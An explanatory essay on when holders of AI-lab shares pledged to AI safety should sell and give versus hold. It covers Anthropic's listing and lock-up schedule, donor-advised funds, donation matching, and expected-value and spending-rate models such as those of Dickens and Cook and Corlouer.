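# When to Give: Selling or Holding AI-Lab Shares Meant for AI Safety Grants

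## Who holds AI-lab shares meant for charity, and what can they do with them?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in shares. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI are now worth enormous sums, and many holders plan to give a large part of theirs away. Some want to fund AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. These donors have to decide when to turn their shares into grants. Selling today would fund work now, but shares kept for two years might fund several times as much work, or almost none.

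Every large donor has to choose between giving now and giving later. This case is unusual because the shares and the cause both depend on how fast AI advances, and many holders expect such rapid progress that "later" could mean 2028 rather than 2050.

### How shares become cash

Founders receive shares when the company starts, and early investors buy them in funding rounds. Employees usually get stock options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder gains only if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later. Employees earn both in steps over several years of work, a process called vesting.

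This wealth hasn't been turned into cash yet. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, and the company normally has to approve any sale. The first chance to sell is usually a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff may sell shares to chosen buyers. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, less than two weeks after completing a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. Current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers, and they bought fewer shares than they wanted. Many staff seem to have thought the price was too low, and so far they look right, since investors valued the company at $965 billion by May.

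Some staff who sold shares in earlier rounds reportedly used the proceeds to exercise more options instead of keeping the cash. This lets them give more if the share price rises, but makes their wealth even more dependent on one company.

The stock-market listing created a much larger opportunity to sell. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Nearly all of this money went to the company, because existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) put each co-founder's planned sale at about $250 million, and seven sales of that size, at the middle of the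 price range then proposed, come to almost exactly 23.6 million shares. So ordinary staff seem to have sold nothing in the offering itself, and their chance to sell came on the open market.

At $83 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), but only $1.1 trillion based on the 13.4 billion shares outstanding reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The higher figure presumably includes options, stock units and other claims that will turn into shares later. Staff hold many of these claims. About 5,300 employees had $232 billion in equity between them at the listing, according to reports cited in Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That averages $44 million each, though early staff surely hold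 far more than recent hires.

### The lock-up

Most of these people can't sell most of their shares yet. After a listing, insiders face a lock-up, a period when they may not sell, which keeps early holders from all selling at once. Many lock-ups end on a single day after about six months, and some coverage, including *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026), describes Anthropic's as a 180-day lock-up. The prospectus, the legal document behind the offering, sets out a more gradual schedule, which MarketWatch describes as follows.

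| Date | Shares that may come free |
| --- | --- |
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
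| Over the next year, about every two weeks after each earnings report | The rest, in stages |

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including options and similar securities, so only about a tenth can be released by 2 February. Not all of that tenth belongs to staff, because the later release dates also cover Class N shares, which are non-voting and mostly belong to business partners.

In the first-day window, staff and the others in their group could together sell at most 10% of their locked holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If 315 million is that 10%, the whole group holds about 3.15 billion shares and options, worth about $260 billion at $83 each before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. This rough estimate is close to the reported $232 billion.

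The share price has swung sharply in the meantime. It opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). By 24 November it had fallen below the $83 offer price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). It went as low as $73.85, then recovered to about $110 by 2 December, according to Moadel. On 4 December it reached a record $124.17 but was back at $114.44 within twenty minutes of the opening bell, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026). A donor's 100,000 shares set aside for charity were worth $7.4 million at the low and $12.4 million at the high, less than two weeks later.

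OpenAI, by contrast, is still private, so its staff have no daily share price or calendar of release dates to watch, and they depend on sales the company arranges. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, flat over two months and nearly 20% short of its internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the valuation OpenAI is seeking from private investors has fallen to $1.25 trillion. Holders of OpenAI shares can't trade on such news, but investors in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, can. SoftBank's shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one Tokyo session, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

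### What the holders have promised

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. ABC News estimated that each would keep a stake worth more than $17 billion after the listing, so each pledge comes to at least about $13 billion at that price. Founders often hold on to shares to keep control, but these co-founders have less reason to do so because a single special share with no economic value, held by a company of the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They can sell or donate their ordinary shares and still outvote everyone else on those matters.

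Anthropic matches its employees' donations. Relatively early employees get a 3:1 match on up to half of their equity, and later ones get a 1:1 match on up to a quarter, though details vary from person to person. If an early employee with $10 million in shares gives the full half, the company adds $15 million to the employee's $5 million, and charities get $20 million. A later employee with the same holding can give up to $2.5 million under the match, in which case charities get $5 million. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors the cost of the match as a non-cash expense, which suggests that it pays the match in shares. If so, the match multiplies both the gift and the exposure to Anthropic's stock.

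Some of these commitments are more binding than others. Donors cannot take back shares they have already put in a charitable account, but a public pledge may not be legally binding. Several senior Anthropic people have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of income, which Transformer notes has no legal force. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that he expects the Anthropic donors to follow through eventually. He also said that very rich people tend to give little early on, because they are busy and working out where to give takes time. Some donors will therefore wait for reasons other than a judgement that giving later is better.

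### Donor-advised funds

Much of this wealth will probably pass through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account to which a donor irrevocably gives money or shares, later recommending which charities should receive grants. The organization that runs the account, called the sponsor, legally owns the assets and makes the final decision on grants, though it usually follows the donor's advice. US law sets no deadline for an individual account to pay out, so money can stay in one for decades.

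An account like this can pay a research charity's salaries or support a university lab. It can't pay for a political campaign. A donor also can't use it to fund an independent researcher directly, though it can fund a charity that makes such grants. Advocacy groups that aren't registered as charities are difficult to fund, and many sponsors won't do it. Funding a safety start-up that is an ordinary company is also awkward.

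These limits matter more for AI safety than for malaria nets, since many AI safety donors care about legislation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety regulation, and by Transformer's count Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians. A donor-advised fund could not have made any of these donations. Someone who thinks politics may be the best use of the money has a reason to keep part of it out of such a fund, even if that means a smaller match or tax benefit.

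A few recipients refuse lab money no matter which account it comes from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

### Four things to do with a share

Someone who has set a share aside for AI safety can fund work immediately only by granting it now, either by giving the share itself to a charity or by selling it and giving the cash.

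Another option is to sell the stock and keep the proceeds, perhaps in bonds or shares in a broad mix of other companies. The money no longer depends on how well the lab does, and the donor can still fund anything, including campaigns and start-ups. But nothing stops donors from spending the money on themselves instead.

The donor can instead move the shares to a donor-advised fund and recommend grants later. The donor can't take the money back after that, but its value may still depend on the market. Many sponsors sell donated stock as soon as it arrives, while some let a large donor keep the position. A donor whose fund still holds Anthropic shares may be as exposed to a crash as one who hasn't given yet.

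The last option is to hold the share, which is what happens if the donor does nothing. The donor can still choose any of the other options later, at whatever price the market then offers.

Holders can't sell their shares before a lock-up ends, so they can't grant or save the proceeds yet. Lock-up agreements commonly let a holder give shares away if the recipient accepts the same restriction, so an early transfer to a donor-advised fund is often possible, but the holder has to check the particular agreement. A direct gift to a small charity may be allowed on the same terms, but it does little good at first because the charity can't pay anyone with shares it can't sell. For a donor whose wealth is all in locked stock, "grant now" therefore means granting at the next release date. Donors with other savings can give those today and replace them later.

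A donor can also sell some shares and keep the rest. Because the shares become sellable in stages, the donor can sell some at each date and decide again at the next, subject to the company's rules on when insiders may trade.

### How long "later" might be

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines think it is likely within a few years. If they are right, donors who hold their shares for a decade may miss the period when grants could affect how AI turns out.

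Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have become very short. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported the same month.

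Both groups are forecasting something slightly different from transformative AI in the sense above. An AI that outperforms every expert could still take years to spread through factories, hospitals and governments, so a donor could accept both forecasts and not expect the economic upheaval until the 2030s. But if the AI Futures Project is right about research, the lock-up already limits donors' choice of when to sell, because Anthropic's schedule keeps releasing shares through much of 2027, the year the group expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers.

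## When does a dollar given later do more good than a dollar given now?

A donor who holds a share is betting on what the share will be worth later and how much good a grant will still do by then. The return multiple, R, is what one dollar of shares held today is worth at the later date. The value of a later dollar, V, is the good done by a dollar granted at that date, divided by the good done by a dollar granted today. If the shares triple (R = 3) but each dollar then does only a quarter as much good (V = 0.25), the held dollar does 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 times as much good as a dollar given today.

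Nobody knows R or V in advance, so the donor has to multiply R by V in each possible future and average the results, weighted by how likely each future is. Holding beats giving now only if that average is above 1. This rule suits donors who want to do the most good on average and don't mind risk.

"Today" here means the first date on which the donor could make the grant. For many Anthropic employees, whose shares are mostly still locked up, that date is spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

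V can fall because the important decisions about AI have already happened, a catastrophe has made money useless, or the donor has lost interest in giving. It can also fall because other people have funded the best projects. The strength of these diminishing returns, written η (the Greek letter eta), is how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as total spending rises. If total spending grows by a factor of G and nothing else changes, then V = 1/G^η. Doubling total spending halves the good done by the next dollar if η is 1, and cuts it by about 30% if η is 0.5. For other people's funding alone to lower V to 0.15, total spending would have to grow nearly sevenfold if η is 1, and 44-fold if η is 0.5.

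### Matches and tax relief

Anthropic's donation match affects when to give only if the donor could lose it by waiting. A 3:1 match turns a $1 gift into $4. If the donor can get the same match today and in three years, both gifts become four times as large, and their ratio is still R × V. Tax relief at a constant rate cancels in the same way.

A match that expires doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because only giving now receives it. With a 3:1 match, each dollar given now produces $4, while holding it produces $R to give later, so holding does more good only if the average of R × V exceeds 4. With a 1:1 match, the average must exceed 2. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at a share price of $95, staff pledges come to about $23 billion and the company's match to roughly $53 billion. That is about $2.30 in matching funds for each dollar pledged, so someone who missed an average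 match would need R × V above 3.3 to make up for it.

Donors can often claim the match or tax relief now and make the grants later. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, describes Gift Aid, a British tax relief scheme under which the government adds 25% to a donation, up to the income tax the donor has paid over the last four years. Someone who saves until retirement and then gives a large sum can run into that cap, but a donor-advised fund lets them take the tax benefit each year and make the grants later. An employee who fears losing a match can likewise move shares into a donor-advised fund, accepting the limits on what it can pay for, and then face the same R × V question about the grants themselves.

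### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They cover three years, and V here is for a donor who funds AI safety.

| What happens (invented) | Chance | R | V | R × V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast AI progress | 40% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Slower progress | 35% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| Share fall | 25% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

In the fast world, the shares quadruple in value, but the money comes late and other donors are rich too. In the slower world, the shares rise a little and grants remain almost as useful as they are today. If the shares fall, many donors lose money at once, and each remaining dollar does slightly more good than a dollar given now.

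The donor should give now, because the average of the last column is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 1.04 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.69, which is below 1. Averaging the return and the value of later grants separately, then multiplying, gives the wrong answer. The average of R is 2.13 and the average of V is 0.615, so their product is 1.31, which would wrongly favor holding.

The shortcut is wrong because it combines the high returns of the fast world with the useful grants of the other two, and in this example the donor never gets both. *When to diversify?*, a forum post on investing for charity, gives the general formula: the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is −0.62, the gap between 1.31 and 0.69.

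Selling the shares and saving the proceeds avoids this penalty. Suppose an index fund, which holds a broad mix of companies, grows to 1.2 times its starting value over the three years whatever happens to AI. Its score is 1.2 × 0.615, or 0.74. This is slightly higher than the lab shares' score, even though their average return is 2.13, because the fund keeps its value when grants are most useful.

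The covariance can also be positive. *When to diversify?* considers an AI safety donor who expects grants to become more effective when AI moves fast, which makes AI stocks more attractive to that donor. As *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* explains, Roth Tran showed in 2019 that philanthropists should invest more in harmful companies than profit alone would justify if the philanthropists' grants become more effective as the world gets worse. A climate donor with oil shares, for instance, has more money when climate grants do the most good. But *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress* notes that faster AI progress might reduce the value of extra safety research, because it might make researchers less likely to finish enough of it in time.

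The table also has only three scenarios, and across them R and V move in almost perfect opposition, with a correlation of about −1. The real correlation would be weaker, since shares can soar for reasons unrelated to safety work, and a crash can come just as a government closes off the best policy options. With the same averages and spreads but a correlation of −0.5, holding would score 1.0, the same as giving now. *When to diversify?* warns that models with only a few scenarios easily miss important features, and this one probably makes holding look worse than a fuller model would.

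### The number in dispute

The slower world and the fall in the share price together contribute about 0.45 to the score, so the fast world has to supply the other 0.55 for the score to reach 1. The fast world has a 40% chance and an R of 4, which multiply to 1.6, so V there must be 0.55 divided by 1.6, or about 0.35. A donor should hold if they think a dollar in the fast world will do more than about a third as much good as a dollar today, and give now if they think it will do less.

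Much of the disagreement about timing is over this number. In July 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson. It presents the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. One reason is that AI workers could then do jobs for which charities struggle to hire people. A few weeks later, Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, published a reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026). It argues that other donors' AI wealth will grow just as quickly and that humans may already have lost influence by the time of the intelligence explosion. According to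 Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure is 30–50%.

Both sides think AI investments could do very well, so most of the gap between 5% and 30–50% must come from V. R still matters, though. MacAskill and Davidson consider returns of 10 to 100 times plausible, and raising R in the fast world from 4 to 10 lowers the break-even V from 0.35 to 0.14. Holding would then score 1.05 even at the table's pessimistic V of 0.15. But R and V are linked, because a tenfold rise would also enrich everyone else who holds AI shares, so a donor who assumes an R of 10 can't keep the same estimate of V.

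### Why the best answer is usually a split

V compares the good done by the next dollar given now with the good done by the next dollar given later. Both amounts fall as more money is given, because the first grants go to the best projects and the next ones go to weaker projects.

Suppose other donors will spend $100 million in a field this year and η is 1. In the worked example, the best alternative to giving now is to sell and save, which scores 0.74. Giving now is better until extra grants raise this year's total to about $136 million, at which point the next dollar does 0.74 as much good as the first extra dollar. If η is 0.5, quality falls more slowly, and giving now is better until the total reaches about $184 million.

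How much to give now therefore depends heavily on the size of the fortune. A donor with $10 million should give it all this year. A donor with $1 billion should keep most of it but give somewhat more than $36 million now, because savings that large would also reduce the good each dollar does in later years. Forethought likewise considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Working out how quickly a large donor should spend the rest requires a model that covers many years.

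The same calculation applies to small donors when others are about to give a lot. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year. If η is 1, it does almost nine times as much good now, so shares would have to grow about ninefold within a year to justify waiting. Kaufman usually gives away half of each year's income and was considering using savings to give more.

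Kaufman also noted that this could turn out wrong because Anthropic might fail, its listing might take years, or its staff might prefer to fund other things. The listing has since happened, but the staff may still prefer to fund other things. A donor with unusual tastes should count only the money likely to go to similar projects. MacAskill similarly argued in 2019 that growth in funding from people who share the donor's values is an especially strong reason to give early.

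### Two earlier frameworks

In a 2019 paper, MacAskill proposed a scorecard rather than a calculation like R × V. The donor scores six factors from 1 to 7: special relationships to people alive now, opportunities, knowledge, values, growth of the movement, and the amount of money available. A total above 24 favors waiting. MacAskill warned against trusting the total, because all the factors count equally and splitting one into several would change the answer. The scorecard is most useful as a list of things that V has to include.

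Of the six, MacAskill thought the amount of money might matter least. At 7% a year after inflation, savings grow about 7.5-fold in thirty years, but better knowledge could make far more difference. Saving a life with malaria bed nets cost about $3,500, while the US government spent about $7 million to save one more life at home, so a donor who learned this could do 2,000 times as much good with the same money. The growth of lab shares has weakened the argument that the amount of money matters least. Anthropic's valuation grew about 2.5-fold between February and May 2026, which few investors in 2019 could expect from an index fund in a decade.

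The paper also described a strategy called "watch then pounce". Suppose the best project today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one appears with a value of 2, and if none does, the best available project loses 20% of its value. The chance that a better project appears within seven years is 52%, so waiting for one has an expected value of 0.52 × 2, or 1.04. That is slightly more than the value of giving now, even though opportunities usually get worse from year to year.

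Waiting for a better project does more good only if the donor has enough time. If the donor has three years, and gives to the best remaining project when nothing better turns up, waiting is worth 0.92 times as much as giving now. Waiting breaks even at about five years. Someone who expects AI to outperform human researchers in 2027 doesn't have that long, although fast progress might create new opportunities more often than once a decade.

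Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth, turned the question into a calculation. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* imagines Mary, who has $1 million and can either give it now or put it in index funds for ten years. The good done by waiting, relative to giving now, is the product of three factors:

- financial returns over the ten years
- persistence, or how far the money still goes to high-impact work at the end
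- the change in cost-effectiveness between the best grants now and the best grants then

The first factor is R, and V is the product of the other two. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that waiting would do more good, with an average ratio of 9. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 0.1 to almost 40.

That average of 9 depends heavily on the best outcomes. Ordinary investment returns explain why waiting usually does more good in the model, but the average is so high mainly because some experts saw a meaningful chance that the field would learn how to do more than ten times as much good per dollar. The experts weren't unanimous, and Founders Pledge described important limits to its survey. The advantage of waiting is smaller in areas where researchers already know more. For help to people alive today, the average ratio was 2.1, and waiting did more good only half the time.

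Persistence mattered least, because a well-designed fund can legally bind the money to charity, but many lab employees haven't bound theirs. Even the co-founders' pledges are only "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the prospectus Canelakes quotes. If a donor has a one-in-ten chance of never giving the money, V should be 10% lower. A change of mind isn't always a loss, and MacAskill would defer to a future self who reached new values through careful reflection. But a donor who grows rich and then decides that the rich owe little is probably acting out of self-interest.

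The Founders Pledge result doesn't apply directly to lab shares. Founders Pledge considered correlations among its factors and found that they didn't change the overall balance. That seems reasonable for an index fund, but for shares in an AI company the correlation can reverse the answer, as the worked example shows. Founders Pledge also warned that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million, and every Anthropic co-founder's budget is above that.

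It did point out that a score below 1 for one date doesn't prove that a donor with lab shares should give today, because another date might score above 1. A donor who rejects a three-year hold could still find it worthwhile to wait six months.

### Waiting in order to learn

A donor who waits can discover that today's favorite project was a mistake. In an online discussion about selling lab shares, one commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate the value of being able to switch projects. In the example, $1 given to the donor's favorite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. If the donor could fund only that project, the shares would have to return more than 70% to justify waiting. But money kept for a year can go to any project, and the donor might have found a much better one by then. The donor therefore values $1.40 of unrestricted money in a year as highly as $1.70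 that must go to the original project, which lowers the required return to 40%.

The freedom to choose later makes each later dollar worth about 21% more. That is a large effect for a single year, but in this example waiting still requires a 40% return, which is high for most investments.

Another participant had learned this from experience. They had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, and a year later they thought the best opportunities lay outside registered charities, which the fund couldn't support. A second commenter drew the opposite lesson, that the donor might have noticed the political opportunities in time if they had been trying to make grants during that year instead of putting off the choice.

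Founders Pledge distinguishes learning that happens whatever the donor does from learning that comes from the donor's own giving. Only the first kind is a reason to wait. Other people's experiments will produce results either way, and reading those results can be cheaper than funding the experiments. But a funder can learn some things only by making grants, such as which research leads keep their promises. Carol N argues that giving more now allows more evaluation of what worked, and that this evaluation takes calendar time. A comment on the Founders Pledge summary adds that experts may be more willing to talk to a funder who is already active in their field.

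In the Forethought conversation, MacAskill worries that scaling up philanthropy may depend on a series of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labor can speed up. If so, a donor who saves everything for the intelligence explosion will reach it with little practice at giving money away.

Donors can get most of this practice by giving away a small part of their money. A donor with $10 million could make $1 million of grants this year, follow them closely, and keep the rest until the results come in. The first grants do good directly and also improve the later ones, which makes the case for them stronger than their direct results alone would.

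The chance to learn more is a reason to delay the grants, but a much weaker reason to keep the shares. Suppose learning makes every later dollar 21% more useful in all three worlds of the example. Holding then scores 0.83 and saving in the index fund scores 0.90, so giving now is still best. If learning made later dollars 40% more useful, saving would score 1.03, which is better than giving now, while holding would score only 0.96. On these numbers, a donor who wants time to think should sell the shares first, unless they expect V in the fast world to be above about 0.2.

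## How fast do spending models say to give when transformative AI may be near?

A donor can compare R with V to decide whether to wait for one particular date, but someone with a large fortune also needs to know how much to give each year. The usual starting point is the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 savings model. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, applied it to donors in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, using a version he credits to the Oxford economist Philip Trammell.

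### The one-fund rule

Suppose a single fund pays for all the work in a field. It earns a steady return, and each year there is some chance that its money stops being useful. The fund does the most good by spending the same share of its remaining money every year:

share = (δ − r(1 − η)) / η

Here r is the yearly return, δ (delta) is the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, and η is, as before, the strength of diminishing returns. In this case, returns diminish only with the fund's own spending, because nobody else pays for the work.

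The rule gives the spending rate at which the fund gains nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar kept for another year grows by r but has a chance δ of becoming useless, so waiting has an advantage of r − δ. Diminishing returns cancel that advantage if spending rises by (r − δ)/η a year. A fund that spends a share s of its assets each year grows at r − s, and so does its spending, so r − s must equal (r − δ)/η. Solving for s gives the rule, which treats all the rates as continuous, so its percentages are approximate for a donor who gives once a year.

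If η is 1, the fund should spend at rate δ whatever the return. Higher returns give the fund more dollars later, but each of those dollars does proportionally less good because the fund is already spending more. For other values of η, the return matters a lot, as these examples show.

| δ | r | Share at η = 0.5 | Share at η = 1 | Share at η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
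| 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | no answer | 20% | 35% |

In the first row the return is higher than the risk, so waiting is better as long as later grants stay good. At η = 0.5 they do, and the fund gives only 10% a year. At η = 2 a much bigger budget would mostly pay for weak projects, so the fund gives more now. In the second row the fund gives faster at η = 0.5 than at η = 2, because the money is more likely to become useless than to grow.

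The third row has a gap because the formula gives −10%. The share is zero or negative whenever r(1 − η) is at least as large as δ. There is then no best plan, because giving nothing forever does no good, and any other plan can be improved by waiting longer. This can only happen if η is below 1, and in practice it means the donor has assumed a return no investment could earn forever.

The recommended rate of giving depends heavily on what a donor counts in δ. Dickens includes extinction, confiscation and a change of heart, but counts advanced AI only where it leads to extinction or to such abundance that money no longer matters. Using the surveys and forecasts available in 2020, he estimated that part of δ at 0.1–3% a year. A donor who accepted the AI Futures Project's latest range, and thought money would be useless once AI beats top experts, would use 40–90%.

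Donors may also change their minds about giving. Dickens estimates from surveys that roughly 10% of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, drift away each year, compared with perhaps 0.5% of institutions built to last. At η = 1, the 10% rate alone would justify giving another 10% of the fund each year. Moving the shares somewhere the donor can't take them back would reduce the risk without requiring faster giving.

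### Letting the danger rise and fall

The rule assumes that δ is constant, but people with short timelines expect the danger to be concentrated in a few years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) presents a model in which δ changes over time. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

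All AI safety donors act together in this model. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and it is friendly if the donors have paid for enough safety research by then. Otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research needed is also unknown. Dickens gave both unknowns a log-normal distribution, which treats twice the median as just as likely as half the median and so allows for very late dates. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend, and they invest the rest in the market. If AGI turns out friendly, they also get value equal to the logarithm of their leftover money.

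If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, spending rises to 5% a year for the first decade, then falls to 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year afterwards.

Even the 5% looks low for a one-in-two chance of AGI within ten years, in large part because the model assigns value to leftover money. William Kiely, a commenter, objected to including that value. He argued that if friendly AGI can deal with all later threats, humanity gets an enormously valuable future whether or not donors have money left, so they should maximize the chance of friendly AGI. Dickens's version allows a slightly higher chance of extinction in return for a larger fortune afterwards.

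Dickens replied that his first version had worked as Kiely wanted. That version called for spending a much larger share each decade and sometimes for spending everything at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. He added the leftover term because he thought that if money could buy nothing else, the model would obviously favor spending on safety, and he wanted to see whether shorter timelines still meant faster spending, which they did. Since he was testing whether spending would speed up, not how fast it should be, Kiely's version is the better guide to the rate for shares a donor has already set aside for AI safety. The ten-year steps are also too coarse to help a donor choose between January 2027 and January 2028.

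### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, went into much more detail about what the money buys. Their funder also controls the whole field's money, but chooses each year how much to spend on research (x) and how much on influence over AI developers and policy (y). With their default inputs, the equations are:

- Yearly change in money, M: rM − x − y
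- Yearly change in research, K: x^0.3 − 0.03K
- Yearly change in influence, I: y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I
- Preparedness, P: (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- Chance of success if AGI arrives now: 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

The first line describes an ordinary savings account. In the second, the exponent 0.3 means that doubling research spending increases a year's research output by only 23%. This corresponds to an η of 0.7 in the one-fund rule. Research goes out of date at a rate of 3% a year.

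Influence is harder to buy and keep. Doubling the spending buys only 15% more (η = 0.8), and half of it disappears in under three years as people change jobs or other labs overtake those the funder knows. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper (the I^0.3 term), but competition makes it more expensive. Cook and Corlouer represent this with a factor c, which they set at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and which eventually falls to 0.02, when a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it did in 2015.

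Preparedness combines research and influence. The weight γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at a very negative ρ the scarcer one limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they thought the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it without influencing developers.

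In the last equation, the probability of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. (The paper's full version of the equation leaves out the "1 divided by", so it would give probabilities above 1, but the simplified version is right.) P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l is the steepness. In the medium-difficulty case, success has a 10% chance if AGI arrives immediately, and l is 0.10, so the field needs 22 more units of preparedness to reach even odds. One unit adds 0.9 percentage points at the start and 2.5 around the middle of the curve, so spending has increasing returns for a while. Even odds are 5.5 units away in the easy case and 64 in the hard one.

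The funder wants the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, after a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes. No formula solves this, so a computer searches for the best spending schedule, but it may not find it.

### What the model found, and what it assumed

Each cell below shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the relative gain in the discounted chance of success over spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

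| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

Shorter timelines mean faster spending in every row, and the difference is largest when the problem is hard. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If it has eight years, it has to start spending at once, and even the best schedule gains only 12%.

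The one-fund rule gives much lower spending rates for roughly the same inputs. An eight-year median corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 9%, or a δ of 11% with the discount added. At η = 0.7, the share to spend each year is then 12% if the money earns 8.5% and 7% if it earns 20%. The two models would give the same rates if the yearly chance of AGI and the return were constant, success rose linearly with research, research never went out of date and influence didn't matter. So the faster spending in Cook and Corlouer's model must come from what they added, probably mainly the S-curve and the rising price of influence.

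The model's inputs date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI safety, about an eighth of the $32.3 billion they counted among donors in effective altruism, and assumed it would grow at 20% a year, slowing toward 8.5% over the next ten years. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. At the time, forecasters put the median date for AGI around 2040. The table starts too late to cover someone who now expects AGI in 2027 or 2028.

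The model also has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook, who chose the defaults, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more, so it matters which inputs change the answer. A higher discount rate speeds up spending. Slower growth in capital lowers the best spending rate, though that rate stays above the growth rate. Spending also speeds up if returns diminish less, or if the funder starts with ten times as much money and can go straight to the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money saves first.

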